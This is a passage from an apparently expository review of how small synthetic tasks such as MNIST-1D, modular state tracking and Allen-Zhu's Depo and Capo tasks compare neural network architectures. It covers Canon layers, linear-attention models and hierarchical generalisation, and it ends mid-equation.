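These biases can still affect later learning, even though they don't show that the original network neglected the harder feature. Lampinen and colleagues trained a new classifier on the MLP's internal values to predict a new label. When both features were equally and highly predictive of that label, the classifier relied more on the easy one.

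It would also be a mistake to assume that a network's answers depend on all the information it contains. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) trained networks on the joined digits and photographs with a modified form of gradient descent, which works in successive rounds to make networks learn more varied features. A simple classifier could identify the photographs much better from the middle layers of late-round networks than from those of early-round networks. Training can therefore make a network represent the complex feature even when the simple one fits every label. One would still have to shuffle the photographs to show that the network's answers depend on them.

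## Small tasks that separate architectures when benchmarks do not

MLPs, convolutional networks and recurrent networks all classify more than 99% of new MNIST digits correctly, so their accuracies differ by less than one percentage point, even if some of these architectures suit images much better than others. A much smaller task can still separate the three if it is hard enough that the networks make mistakes.

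### Digits in one dimension

*Scaling down Deep Learning* (Greydanus, 2020) introduced such a task, MNIST-1D. Each example is a row of 40 numbers, whereas an MNIST image has 784 pixels. A short program generates the rows from ten templates, one per digit, each with 12 hand-picked values that look like the digit when plotted as a curve. The program adds 36 to 60 points of padding, moves the digit to a random position and changes its scale. It then adds a constant slope and random noise, which a filter smooths into bumps that are easy to mistake for parts of a digit. Finally, it reduces the curve to 40 points.

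The standard version has 4,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples. The table gives test accuracy in percent, and guessing would score 10%. The recurrent network is a GRU.

| Data | Linear classifier | MLP | Convolutional | Recurrent | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94 | over 99 | over 99 | over 99 | over 99 |
| MNIST-1D | 32 | 68 | 94 | 91 | 96 |
| MNIST-1D, shuffled | 32 | 68 | 56 | 57 | about 30 |

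For the last row, Greydanus shuffled the 40 positions at random, using the same new order for every example. The shuffle can be undone, so it loses no information and changes only which numbers are neighbours. It made no difference to the MLP, which fits the earlier result by Li and colleagues that reordering the inputs doesn't affect an MLP trained with Adam, as this one was.

A convolutional network depends on neighbouring values, because its shared filters detect the same short patterns everywhere in the row. After shuffling, moving a digit by one place produces a completely different pattern. The convolutional network fell by 38 points, ending 12 points below the MLP, and the recurrent network fell by 34. A lead that came only from size or training settings would have survived the shuffling, so their advantage on the original data came from a spatial bias. This bias suits data where nearby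 values belong together and a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Shuffling removes both kinds of structure at once, so it can't show how much each contributed.

MNIST-1D is small but fully labelled, and its test examples come from the same distribution as its training examples. The tasks with one to four examples use probe inputs, on which two rules disagree, to identify which of several rules a network has learned. MNIST-1D has no such inputs and instead measures how well each architecture's bias suits the data.

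Greydanus also found that a densely connected network can acquire some of this spatial bias through pruning. He repeatedly trained the network, deleted its smallest weights and reset the others to their starting values, until 92% of the weights were gone. After retraining, the pruned network did better than the full one. It kept this advantage when he reversed every row, which leaves neighbours together, but shuffling hurt it much more. The surviving weights in its first layer were adjacent more often than chance would predict. The pruned network also kept its advantage with new random starting weights, so the pattern of connections helped.

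A ranking on MNIST-1D doesn't necessarily hold on larger datasets. An activation function optimised on MNIST-1D clearly beat ReLU and other common choices there, but ranked in the middle on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### How many examples each network needs

Two networks with the same accuracy may need very different amounts of data to reach it. Suppose one network needs 1,000 examples to learn a rule and another needs 100,000. Both fail with 500 examples and score 100% with a million, so a benchmark with either training set size would show no difference. Measuring the smallest training set each network needs avoids this problem because the experimenter doesn't have to choose a size in advance.

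Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, used this measure to compare Transformers with recurrent networks. They defined the minimal sample size as

N* = min { N : min_φ L(φ; N) ≤ ε },

where L(φ; N) is the loss on held-out sequences after training on N examples with settings φ. They tried three learning rates and five random seeds at each size, and counted the size as sufficient if any of the fifteen runs reached a loss of 10⁻⁴. A search over sizes then located N*. The whole study took more than 200,000 training runs.

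The tasks involved *state tracking*, which means keeping a record up to date as new information arrives. In the main task, a network reads numbers and adds them modulo m, so the total starts again from zero when it reaches m. With m = 5, the sequence 2, 1, 0, 3, 4 has the running totals 2, 3, 3, 1, 0. With m = 2, the task is to compute the parity of the whole string. The researchers used moduli from 2 to 100 and maximum sequence lengths from 5 to 30, and trained the networks with three kinds of target output.

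| Training format | Output for 2, 1, 0, 3, 4 |
|---|---|
| Outcome only | 0, after the whole sequence |
| Chain of thought | 2, 3, 3, 1, 0, after the whole sequence |
| Aligned chain of thought | Each running total as soon as its number arrives |

Six-layer Transformers trained only on the final answer failed on all but the shortest sequences and smallest moduli. Single-layer recurrent networks learned much harder versions from orders of magnitude fewer examples. But when the training data included the running totals, the best format for them depended on the architecture. With a modulus of 5 and a maximum length of 20, the Transformer needed about 1,700 examples with an ordinary chain of thought and about two million with an aligned one. Recurrent networks did best with the aligned format. They struggled with the ordinary chain of thought, probably because they had to remember the whole sequence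 before writing the first total.

Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the difference to an *induction bias*, named by analogy with the induction step in a mathematical proof. A recurrent network has access only to its current memory, so it has to update the total each time a number arrives. Once it has learned that step, it can repeat it for a sequence of any length. A Transformer can look back at the whole sequence and compute the total in some other way, which may work for only one length.

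Their results on training across different lengths support this. Training recurrent networks on one length improved their performance on others, while Transformers gained almost nothing from data of other lengths and sometimes did worse. The Transformers could learn a single fixed length fairly efficiently, but needed much more data to learn several. These results add measurements to the earlier finding by Bhattamishra and colleagues that LSTMs easily learned the parity of 40 bits while Transformers had trouble fitting it.

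N* has its own weaknesses. It records the best of fifteen runs, so it is a poor guide to a typical run. Each run had a limit of 250,000 training steps, so slow learning can look like a shortage of data. The search also assumes that if one training set is large enough, any larger set is too. That assumption failed for Paren's Transformers on noiseless parities when he stopped training after 10,000 steps. The effect may be smaller with the much higher limit here, but it could still make a Transformer's N* look too high.

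### Five artificial skills for language models

Differences in benchmark scores between language models can come from the random seed rather than the architecture. Academic studies of new architectures typically take models with about 1.3 billion parameters (weights), train them to predict the next token in about 100 billion tokens of text, which is called *pretraining*, and then test them on questions about many subjects. In Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2025), Allen-Zhu trained the same Transformer at this scale with eight random seeds, and its scores varied by as much as 4 percentage points on one common test and 9 on another. The gains reported for new architectures are often about 2 points, which could easily be luck. Allen-Zhu also found that none of the models did better than guessing on the simplest two-step question, so such questions couldn't rank the architectures either.

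His alternative was to train models of at most about 100 million parameters on artificial data, with one skill at a time.

| Task | Skill | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Depo | Reasoning depth | Follow k links around a circular chain |
| Brevo | Reasoning breadth | List everything an item depends on, with prerequisites first |
| Capo | Knowledge capacity | Store invented biographies, each seen 100 times |
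| Mano | Use of stored knowledge | Do arithmetic modulo 23 |
| Lano | Hierarchical structure | Write valid sentences in an artificial grammar |

In Depo, the model might read the shuffled links C→A, B→C, A→D and D→B. To find the item three links after A, it must pass through D and B to reach C. It has to answer without writing down D and B, because written steps would turn the question into a series of easy lookups. In the real task, the chains have up to 375 items. A Mano question might be "+ × 5 7 − 2 9", which means (5 × 7) + (2 − 9) = 28, so the answer is 5 modulo 23. The model has to learn the addition, subtraction and multiplication tables from the examples.

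Allen-Zhu chose tasks that need several layers of processing and use skills that matter for real text. He avoided tests on inputs longer than those in training because the results vary too much with the random seed. All the tasks except Capo supply new examples at every training step, so their difficulty doesn't come from a shortage of labels. Easy and hard questions appear together, which lets a model learn to follow one link before two.

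All the models train for the same number of steps on a given task, so a low score means that a model learns the skill slowly, and it might still learn it with longer training. Even these tasks gave some noisy results, such as smaller models sometimes beating larger ones on Mano. Allen-Zhu therefore tested most tasks at three levels of difficulty with four model sizes and looked for patterns that held throughout.

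### Canon layers

The small tasks led Allen-Zhu to a new component. Suppose a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, and the model has to predict B. The second A can attend to the first, but the first A contains no information about the B after it, because tokens in a language model can't attend to later ones. A Transformer usually solves this with two attention layers. The first copies A's representation to the position of B, and the second finds that position and retrieves B. The first layer only passes information to the next token.

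A *Canon layer* does this directly. If hₜ is the list of numbers that represents token t, the layer computes

h′ₜ = hₜ + w₀ ⊙ hₜ + w₁ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + w₂ ⊙ hₜ₋₂ + w₃ ⊙ hₜ₋₃,

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Each entry has four learned weights of its own, which are the same at every position in the text. The layer is therefore a very small convolution over the current token and the three before it, added to the original representation. The name comes from the musical canon, in which a melody returns after fixed delays.

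Allen-Zhu places these layers at up to four points in each block: before and inside attention, and before and inside the small MLP. In a model with 8 billion parameters, all of them together add about 5.5 million weights, or 0.07%. Earlier designs also used short convolutions, but mostly inside the attention or recurrent part and without adding the original representation back.

In a simple copying test with 500 tokens, a one-layer Transformer needed at least 128 numbers to represent each token, but with Canon layers it needed only 16. The gains on Depo were larger than this would suggest. On the easier version of Depo, a standard Transformer scored close to zero on questions with four links, while adding Canon layers let it answer more than half of the eight-link questions correctly. On the harder version, the standard network failed completely, but with Canon layers it was highly accurate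 even at 16 links. Each link there takes 10 to 14 tokens, so a Canon layer, which reaches back only three tokens, can't cover a whole link by itself. Gains on the other skills were smaller, such as 10–15% more stored knowledge per parameter on Capo.

Allen-Zhu concludes that Canon layers speed up stage-by-stage learning, because they give each block a direct route for errors on harder questions to correct the representations of earlier tokens. The gain in reasoning depth is too large for saving one attention layer to explain, and most of it disappeared when he put Canon layers only in the first block. In some cases, networks with and without the layers learned one-link questions equally fast and differed only on longer chains. He expects that a standard Transformer could eventually reach similar accuracy with unlimited training.

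### A component that distorted the comparison

Allen-Zhu also tested *linear models*, which replace attention with a memory of fixed size, so the cost of each new token doesn't grow with the length of the text. The simplest was gated linear attention (GLA). For each token, the network computes a key kₜ, which works like an address, and a value vₜ to store there. It then updates its memory S by

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ Diag(αₜ) + vₜkₜᵀ,

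where αₜ controls how quickly old entries fade. Gated DeltaNet (GDN) has a more elaborate rule:

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − αₜSₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ.

GDN looks up what the memory already returns for the key and adds only a correction. Suppose nothing fades, the memory returns 3 for a key of length 1, and the new value is 5. GLA adds 5 to the existing 3, so the memory then returns 8. With βₜ = 1, GDN adds only the difference of 2, so the memory returns 5.

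GLA did worst in the first comparison on the small tasks, while GDN sometimes beat the Transformer. But GDN and Mamba2 included short convolutions, which GLA and the Transformer lacked. Mamba2 fell to GLA's level when Allen-Zhu removed its convolution. When he added Canon layers to GLA, it could follow four links instead of one, and it matched or beat Mamba2. Someone who saw only the first comparison would have credited the elaborate memory rules with gains that came from a simple convolution.

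With Canon layers in every architecture, two large differences remained. Linear models stored about 40% more knowledge per parameter than Transformers, but Transformers could follow chains two to four times as long.

A lack of memory can't explain why the linear models follow shorter chains. In one version of Depo, a chain takes fewer than 1,700 bits to store, and Mamba2's memory holds about 1.2 million numbers. The linear models had trouble reaching 99% accuracy even on one or two links, and errors compound along a chain. If a model got each link right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all four links of a chain right 66% of the time and all eight links of a longer one 43% of the time.

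Most of these differences disappeared when Allen-Zhu trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. Transformers scored about the same with and without Canon layers, and most of the linear models with Canon layers scored close to one another. But GLA without any convolution was still clearly weaker than the rest, and linear models were still worse than Transformers at finding information in a supplied text.

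### Sixty-four larger runs

Two explanations fit this result. The differences on small tasks might not matter for real text, or the runs might have been too small and noisy to show them. In Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2025), Allen-Zhu tried to decide between them by training 64 models from scratch, with 1.3, 3 or 8 billion parameters each. He trained most of them on 1 trillion tokens of filtered and partly rewritten web text, and a few on 2 trillion. Training one 8-billion-parameter model took about 40,000 GPU-hours and cost roughly $100,000, while a run on the small tasks takes between 10 and 128 GPU-hours.

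Each comparison used the same data in the same order, the same seed and the same number of layers. The linear models were two new versions, GLA5 and GDN2, and a modified Mamba2. All three had the same memory size and the same split of parameters between their recurrent part and their MLP. The table gives the average score on 13 standard tests of knowledge and common sense after training on 1 trillion tokens, first without the full set of Canon layers and then with it. The linear models kept their built-in convolutions in both cases.

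| Architecture | 1.3 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 57.7 → 58.9 | 62.3 → 63.8 | 66.9 → 67.7 |
| GLA5 | 56.9 → 59.7 | 63.0 → 64.2 | 67.6 → 68.0 |
| GDN2 | 58.0 → 59.4 | 63.7 → 64.2 | 68.0 → 68.2 |
| Mamba2 | 58.1 → 58.1 | 62.4 → 63.6 | 67.3 → 67.2 |

The Transformers improved at every size, gaining between 1.3 and 2.9 points on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. The smallest standard Transformer scored no higher on average after training on 2 trillion tokens than after 1 trillion, while the version with Canon layers beat both scores after 1 trillion. The 1-trillion and 2-trillion-token runs used different batch sizes and learning rates, so this comparison is less exact than the others.

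Allen-Zhu also measured the gain as a saving in training data, by finding when the model with Canon layers first reached the standard model's final MMLU score. The 8-billion-parameter model got there with about 28% fewer tokens, and the saving was 25–32% across the three sizes at 1 trillion tokens. MMLU scores jump by 2 or 3 points between checkpoints, so using the first crossing favours Canon layers a little. But the learning rate was still falling at that point, and models usually improve as it falls, so a run planned to stop there might have scored higher. Smoothing the curves for the largest model gave savings of 25.5–28.1%. The estimates for the smallest model were much less certain, and one ranged from 21% to 46% when he moved the target score by a point either way.

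With the additional Canon layers, GLA5 caught up with GDN2 on the average of the 13 tests, and their training losses were nearly identical. GDN2 still led on MMLU, by 1.3 points at 3 billion parameters and by 1 point at 8 billion. Allen-Zhu suggests that GDN's elaborate memory rule mostly learns to do what a short convolution does. This is a form of simplicity bias, in which an architecture can express a complicated operation but learns a simple one.

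### What the standard scores hid

At every size, GLA5 and GDN2 with Canon layers scored higher than the best Transformer on the 13 tests, which depend mainly on knowledge stored in the weights. To test whether models could use information in the prompt, Allen-Zhu gave each one five sentences such as "[name] was born in the year of 1987", separated by varying amounts of unrelated Wikipedia text, and asked for one person's birth year. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the 8-billion-parameter models. Choosing one of the five years at random would score 20%.

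| Tokens of unrelated text | Transformers | Linear models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | at least 99.1 | at least 99.1 |
| 500 | at least 99.5 | 94.9–98.2 |
| 2,000 | over 97 | at most 68.2 |
| 4,000 | 94.6 for the better one | at most 50.2 |

Every model did almost perfectly without the extra text, so they could all do the task itself. The extra text lowered accuracy more in smaller models, and the least accurate linear model fell to 72.5% with only 500 tokens of it. The smaller linear models had trained on longer passages than the Transformers, which should have helped them.

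A popular retrieval test barely detected the problem. It places a sentence about a "special magic number" in a long text, and at 500 tokens every model found the number at least 99.4% of the time. That sentence stands out from its surroundings far more than a birth year does among the other facts in an encyclopedia.

He also tested the models on a two-step question. The prompt gives the birth years of three people and pairs each with a new person born the same year. The model must then give the birth year of one of the new people. Guessing scores 33.3%. With no unrelated text in the prompt, every model scored within five points of that except the 8-billion-parameter Transformers, which reached about 50%. Most of their advantage disappeared when he added 500 tokens of unrelated text. The small tasks had shown that Transformers learn to follow long chains much faster than linear models do,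 but web text seems to contain too few examples for models of this size to learn to follow even two steps.

### How well the predictions held

The table compares the main findings from the small tasks with both sets of runs on web text.

| Finding on small tasks | 1.3 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 1.3–8 billion parameters, 1–2 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Canon layers improve Transformers | No clear gain | Higher average in every matched pair |
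| GLA with Canon layers matches GDN | Differences within noise | Matches on the average, but not fully on MMLU |
| Canon layers help GLA most, then GDN, then Mamba2 | Not visible | True of training loss, but not of test scores at 3 billion parameters |
| Linear models are worse at retrieval | Visible | Clearly visible |
| Transformers learn longer chains faster | All models near guessing | Nearly all models near guessing |

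The third finding is less well supported than Allen-Zhu suggests. He reports that the order holds at every size, but at 3 billion parameters Mamba2's average score on the 13 tests rose by 1.2 points, the same as GLA5's and more than twice as much as GDN2's.

The result for Transformers is the strongest. Allen-Zhu trained them with and without Canon layers at four combinations of size and token budget, each with two learning rates. This gives eight pairs that differ only in the Canon layers, and the average was higher with them in all eight. If the layers made no difference and the pairs were independent, this would happen once in 256 times. The pairs aren't fully independent, since they share most of their data and a single seed, because repeating runs of this size would have been too expensive. Still, in each of the four combinations, the worse run with Canon layers beat the better run without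 them.

Comparisons among the linear models are much less certain. At 8 billion parameters, many of the gaps are only 0.2 to 0.4 points, and without repeated seeds there is no way to tell how much of that is noise.

The Transformers with Canon layers also applied rotary position encoding, their usual method of encoding word order, to only a quarter of the entries in each attention head. Allen-Zhu made this change because it had worked better on the small tasks. The gain is therefore the combined effect of this change and the Canon layers. The larger runs also used more tokens and better text than the runs with 100 billion tokens, and he can't say which made the difference visible.

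Allen-Zhu designed the small tasks, used them to develop the Canon layer, and ran the large-scale test. Gains on the small tasks alone are therefore weak evidence for Canon layers, since he could adjust the design until it did well on them. The standard benchmarks are a better check because other researchers wrote them. For the comparison between GLA and GDN, the two papers don't establish that the prediction came before its test. Allen-Zhu first released the small-task paper in May 2025 but added the GDN experiments in a later version, and the current version already mentions early results from the large runs.

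The large runs also don't test his explanation for the gains. On the small tasks, Canon layers helped most with following long chains. The large models could barely follow two links, so better chaining can hardly explain their higher MMLU scores. The increase in stored knowledge on Capo is a more plausible cause, because MMLU tests a lot of knowledge. The small tasks did not predict the size of the effect either, since a two- to fourfold gain in reasoning depth corresponded to a gain of about one point on the benchmark average.

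Other researchers' work supports some of the findings. Allen-Zhu cites a proof that models with a fixed-size memory are limited in copying, and an earlier study in which an 8-billion-parameter Mamba2 model trained on 3.5 trillion tokens was weak at looking up entries in a phone book. The evidence for Canon layers in both papers comes from his own runs. He notes that two much larger open models, Inkling and Marin, have since added short convolutions at similar points in their networks. This suggests that other developers find the idea useful, but an independent replication would need matched runs with and without the layers. He has published the code and results for all 64 runs, and the weights of the 16 Transformers, so others can repeat the retrieval tests on those models without retraining them.

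## Small-task findings that changed with the task, the data or the tuning

Canon layers helped Transformers on small tasks and, by a smaller margin, in much larger runs. But several other small-task findings changed when researchers trained for longer, used a different objective, pretrained the models or switched to another kind of data. In one case, a difference appeared only with longer inputs.

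### Questions and verb agreement

English speakers turn "The dog can run" into a question by moving "can" to the front. Two rules fit this example. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb in the sentence. The hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause, so it depends on how the words group into phrases. The rules agree on "The dog can chase the cat that can't swim" but differ on "The dog that can't swim can run", where the linear rule gives "Can't the dog that swim can run?" and the hierarchical rule gives "Can the dog that can't swim run?"

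In *Does Syntax Need to Grow on Trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) trained networks on ambiguous examples of this kind from an artificial grammar with 68 words. They then tested the networks on sentences where the two rules move different auxiliaries. They scored only the first word of each question, which is enough to tell which auxiliary the network moved.

The preference for the hierarchical rule on questions might be specific to questions, so they added a second task, changing past-tense sentences to the present tense. In "The dog near the cats slept", the verb becomes "sleeps" if it agrees with its subject and "sleep" if it agrees with the nearest noun. The training examples again fitted both rules.

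They tested simple recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs, each with no attention, location-based attention or content-based attention. Location-based attention selects a position without using the content there, which content-based attention does use. They also tested a network that follows a parse tree, combining words into phrases and phrases into sentences. They trained each version from 100 random starts, and the table gives the typical preference.

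| Network | Auxiliary moved | Noun the verb agreed with |
|---|---|---|
| GRU with location-based attention | Main | Nearest |
| Simple recurrent network with content-based attention | Main | Nearest |
| Six other sequential networks | First | Nearest |
| LSTM designed to build phrases on its own | First | Nearest |
| Tree network with correct parse trees | Main | Subject |

Two of the sequential networks seemed to have a hierarchical bias on the question task, but the second task showed that they didn't. Only the tree network chose the hierarchical rule on both tasks, and it lost this preference when its trees didn't match the real phrases. Marking the phrases with brackets in the text did not give a GRU the same preference.

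These were differences in preference, since a GRU and a tree network both learned either question rule perfectly when the training examples fit only that rule. A small change to the LSTM, keeping its memory values between −1 and 1 as a GRU does, also made it choose the main auxiliary more often. McCoy and colleagues suggest that unbounded memory makes it easier to count positions, and so to find the first auxiliary. That would fit Kharitonov and Chaabouni's finding that LSTMs can learn to count from one example.

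McCoy and colleagues concluded that human-like generalisation may require an architecture with syntactic structure built in. Their evidence was good for the time, with two tasks, many random starts and several controls. But they stopped training soon after the networks stopped improving on familiar sentence types, and they trained every network to turn one sentence into another. Later studies changed both conditions.

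### Longer training and other objectives

Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, trained Transformers on the same two tasks for 300,000 steps, continuing long after accuracy on familiar sentence types had levelled off. Stopping at that point, as earlier studies of Transformers had done, would have left average accuracy on the probe sentences below 40% for questions and below 50% for verbs. By the end of training, it had risen to nearly 90% for questions and nearly 80% for verbs.

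Murty and colleagues found that depth also mattered when they trained networks with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 layers, using ten random starts for each. Most runs at intermediate depths eventually passed 80% on the probes, while very shallow and very deep networks rarely or never did. Earlier studies that reported failure used Transformers with one to three layers or twelve. Someone who compared a two-layer Transformer with a tree network would therefore have blamed the architecture for a result that depended partly on depth and stopping time.

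Experimenters can't use an in-distribution test to decide how long to train, because accuracy on familiar sentences is already near its maximum when the preference begins to change. Only the probes detect the change. Murty and colleagues also used a lenient measure, scoring only the first word of each question. In the earlier experiments, the tree network got the whole question right 69% of the time, but the other networks almost never did, even those that usually moved the right auxiliary.

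Murty and colleagues' Transformers were language models, which learn to predict each word from the words before it. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) tested whether this objective mattered by training Transformers with five objectives on five data sets, including German questions and passive sentences. Only language modelling consistently led to strong hierarchical generalisation.

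*Prefix language modelling*, one of the other objectives, allows a close comparison with language modelling. The Transformer reads the same text in the same order, but the loss covers only the output. For a statement and question that together take 21 tokens, language modelling trains on predictions for all 21, while prefix language modelling trains only on predictions for the last ten. The extra training signal in language modelling therefore comes from predicting the input sentences.

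The question data include sentences with a relative clause on the subject, which the network only has to copy. Predicting those sentences word by word may teach a network about phrases. A network that copies "The dogs that chase the cat do run" can take "do" from its input, but one that predicts the sentence has to choose "do" over "does" based on "dogs", even though "cat" is nearer. This can't be the whole explanation, because the corresponding sentences in the tense task are all in the past tense, where the verb has the same form for singular and plural subjects.

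Ahuja and colleagues offer a more general explanation based on simplicity. They compared hierarchical grammars with grammars that generate sentences strictly from left to right. For a grammar G and data D, Bayes' rule gives

P(G | D) ∝ P(G) P(D | G),

where P(G) is higher for simpler grammars. Taking negative logarithms turns the product into the two-part code described earlier:

−log₂ P(G) − log₂ P(D | G),

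the bits for the grammar plus the bits for the data. A hierarchical grammar can describe a noun phrase once and use it for both subjects and objects, whereas a left-to-right grammar may have to describe it separately for each. On their simplified agreement task, Transformers generalised hierarchically where the hierarchical grammar had the higher probability. They failed to do so in a case where the left-to-right grammar was more probable.

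Which rule is simplest depends on what the network has to model. "Move the first auxiliary" is a very short rule for forming questions. But a network that models whole sentences also has to account for their structure, and for that task the hierarchical description can be shorter. The evidence for this account is a correlation on a small artificial language, so it doesn't show that the Transformers performed anything like this calculation.

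The mix of training examples also matters. When Ahuja and colleagues removed selected attention heads from trained Transformers, they found some parts of the network that followed the linear rule and others that followed the hierarchical one. Both persisted throughout training on ambiguous data, even when the network as a whole mostly followed one rule. Adding examples that only the hierarchical rule could explain made the parts that followed the linear rule disappear. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) also attributes unstable hierarchical generalisation to the training data.

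McCoy and colleagues had tried a less direct change to the data. They trained a GRU on both tasks at once, with unambiguous data for one of them. This usually made little difference, but verb agreement became hierarchical when the sentences in both tasks had auxiliaries. They think this success was probably spurious, because the question data already contained examples of the agreement that the probes tested.

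The original results for recurrent networks still hold under the original training procedure, and the warning against inferring a general bias from one task still applies. However, ordinary Transformers generalised hierarchically on both tasks, which contradicts the broader suggestion that this requires a tree-shaped architecture. Murty and colleagues did not train recurrent networks for longer, so their results don't show whether longer training would have changed the findings for those networks too.

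### Pretraining before the comparison

Longer training changed how one architecture behaved, and pretraining can also change the size of the gap between two architectures. *State-space models*, such as Mamba2, are among the fixed-memory linear models described earlier. Researchers have compared them with Transformers on tests that require combining information from distant parts of a long sequence.

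*Never Train from Scratch* (2023) reports that pretraining on a task's own data narrowed the gap between Transformers and state-space models on long-sequence tests. Pretraining supplies what the paper's full title calls "data-driven priors", which here means starting weights that already reflect the structure of the data. Random starting weights do not, so an architecture whose design happens to suit long sequences has an advantage when training begins from them. With pretraining, another architecture may be able to learn the same structure from the inputs before it sees any labels.

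Like the meta-learning described at the beginning, this pretraining reduces differences between architectures. But it needs only the task's own data, so an experimenter can use it on an existing benchmark without collecting more.

Comparing networks trained from random weights is still a reasonable way to study what the architecture itself contributes, but it is a poor way to choose one for a setting where everyone pretrains. When comparing architectures after pretraining, both should get the same pretraining data and a similar amount of tuning, or the extra training could create a new gap.

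### Activation functions fitted to a task

The earlier sampling experiments linked ReLU units to simple functions. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a preference for such functions suits every kind of data by learning the activation function from the data.

They defined the function by its height at about 50 points, typically between −5 and 5, and joined the points with straight lines. An inner loop trained a network's weights while the function stayed fixed. An outer loop then adjusted the function to reduce the network's error on held-out examples. Each round used new random weights and a new split of the data, so that the function would work in later training runs and not just with one set of weights.

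On four standard image-classification data sets, the learned activation functions improved MLPs only slightly or not at all. When the search started from ReLU, it ended close to GELU, a smooth version of ReLU that many current networks use. Starting from zero led to wave-like functions that worked about as well. ReLU is therefore close to one good solution for these images, but not necessarily the only one.

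The result changed when the networks had to predict the class as a number. For MNIST, the correct output for a picture of a 3 is 3.0, and the network's output is rounded to the nearest digit for scoring. The images and classes were the same, but the learned activation functions now clearly beat ReLU. Digits that look alike, such as 3 and 8, can be far apart as numbers, so the output may have to change sharply between similar images.

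Teney and colleagues measured complexity by how much the output rises and falls along a straight line between two training inputs. Higher complexity went with higher accuracy when networks predicted numbers, but not when they classified inputs. Chang and colleagues object that large outputs can inflate this kind of measure, but the problem is less serious when networks predict numbers, because the targets fix the scale of the output.

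Across 16 real tabular data sets, ReLU MLPs generally did worse than decision trees, which split the data by thresholds on one column at a time. Learned activation functions removed this gap. A separate learned function for each input column did best and sometimes beat the trees. But the best level of complexity varied, and on some data sets a simple function was best and ReLU did quite well.

The learned activation functions also affected how much networks relied on shortcuts. On images that joined a digit to a photograph, like those used by Shah and colleagues, ReLU MLPs again relied on the digit. Teney and colleagues could shift this preference toward the photograph by learning an activation function on held-out examples in which only the photograph was informative. This gave the method information that the ambiguous training set lacked. With enough further training, MLPs with the learned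 function still came to rely mainly on the digit.

Algorithmic tasks showed the largest differences. On addition modulo 27, MLPs with learned activation functions converged about ten times as fast as those with ReLU. The learned functions also transferred across 22 algorithmic tasks, where average accuracy was 19.9% with ReLU, 54.0% with functions learned on a single task, and 61.5% with one function learned on all 22. One function can therefore serve many tasks, but the 61.5% doesn't measure how well it would do on a new task, because it was learned on all the tasks tested.

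### Transformers tuned for one task

A function that transfers among simple arithmetic tasks in an MLP may not help a Transformer with other skills. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to small Transformers. They learned functions to replace the GELU units and the softmax that turns attention scores into proportions. They then fixed those functions, trained new networks with them on every task, and averaged the results over six random seeds.

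The standard Transformer's size and learning rate were tuned for each task, and the modified version was given the same settings, so any advantage from tuning favoured the standard version. On its own task, the modified version usually learned faster and more reliably. On four-digit addition, for example, it converged two to three times as fast.

The numbers below are part of the comparison across tasks. They are differences in accuracy from a standard Transformer, in percentage points, after a fixed number of training steps. In the search task, the network finds a marker in a list and returns the item after it.

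| Architecture tuned for | Memorising | Addition | Search | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising | +43 | +9 | −10 | −15 |
| Addition | +17 | +15 | +7 | +13 |
| Search | +1 | −8 | +12 | +15 |
| Copying | 0 | −11 | +11 | +19 |

Tuning for addition helped with copying, but tuning for copying hurt addition. An experimenter who measured only one of these effects would misjudge how compatible the two tasks are.

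Teney and colleagues describe the modified architectures as very task-specific, but in their full results, which cover eight tasks, a good deal of the benefit carries over from one task to another. Architectures tuned for a different task beat the standard Transformer by at least one point in 37 of 56 cases and were worse by at least one point in 13. For four of the eight tasks, an architecture tuned for another task did best, though sometimes by only a point.

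The gains were much smaller on ordinary text and computer code. On a collection of simple children's stories, the best modified version's next-token accuracy ranged from 0.1 points below the standard Transformer's to 2.4 points above it, depending on network size. These figures are for the best of several variants, which slightly favours the modified architecture. The gain was larger early in training than later.

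Architectures tuned for one language data set worked about equally well on others, including code. So the finding that Transformers are far from optimal on small algorithmic tasks holds less strongly for language. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are tiny by current standards and that the remaining differences might vanish with more data. They still consider these differences worth studying because a better inductive bias could reduce how much data a network needs.

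### Different image tasks

Image tasks may not all favour a strong simplicity bias. Chang and colleagues tested this on CLIP models, large networks pretrained to match images with captions. They changed the strength of the bias in convolutional versions by smoothing the ReLU units, and in Transformer versions by rescaling values inside the layers.

Two convolutional networks did best with more smoothing on CIFAR-10 and related test sets than on iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs. Even with the same training data, the effect of smoothing depended on the test. In the smaller network, smoothing raised accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images from 96.0% to 96.7%, but under one standard attack it lowered accuracy on adversarial examples (images with tiny changes designed to cause mistakes) from 41.2% to 26.6%.

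The evidence for a difference between architectures is weaker. Chang and colleagues report that, averaged over two tests on iWildCam, the Transformer did best with a slightly weaker simplicity bias and the convolutional networks with a stronger one. On photographs taken under different conditions from the training set, the Transformer's score rose from 24.7 to about 26.6 whether they weakened the bias slightly or strengthened it. The advantage of weakening it came from the in-distribution test, where the gain was about one point.

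### When a small task shows no difference

A small task can also make architectures look more alike than they are. *MLPs Learn In-Context* (Tong and Pehlevan, 2024) compared MLPs and Transformers on *in-context learning*, in which a network learns a new task from examples in its input without changing its weights. Many explanations of this ability depend on attention, which MLPs lack.

In one task, each input contained pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) generated by

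yᵢ = xᵢ · β + noise,

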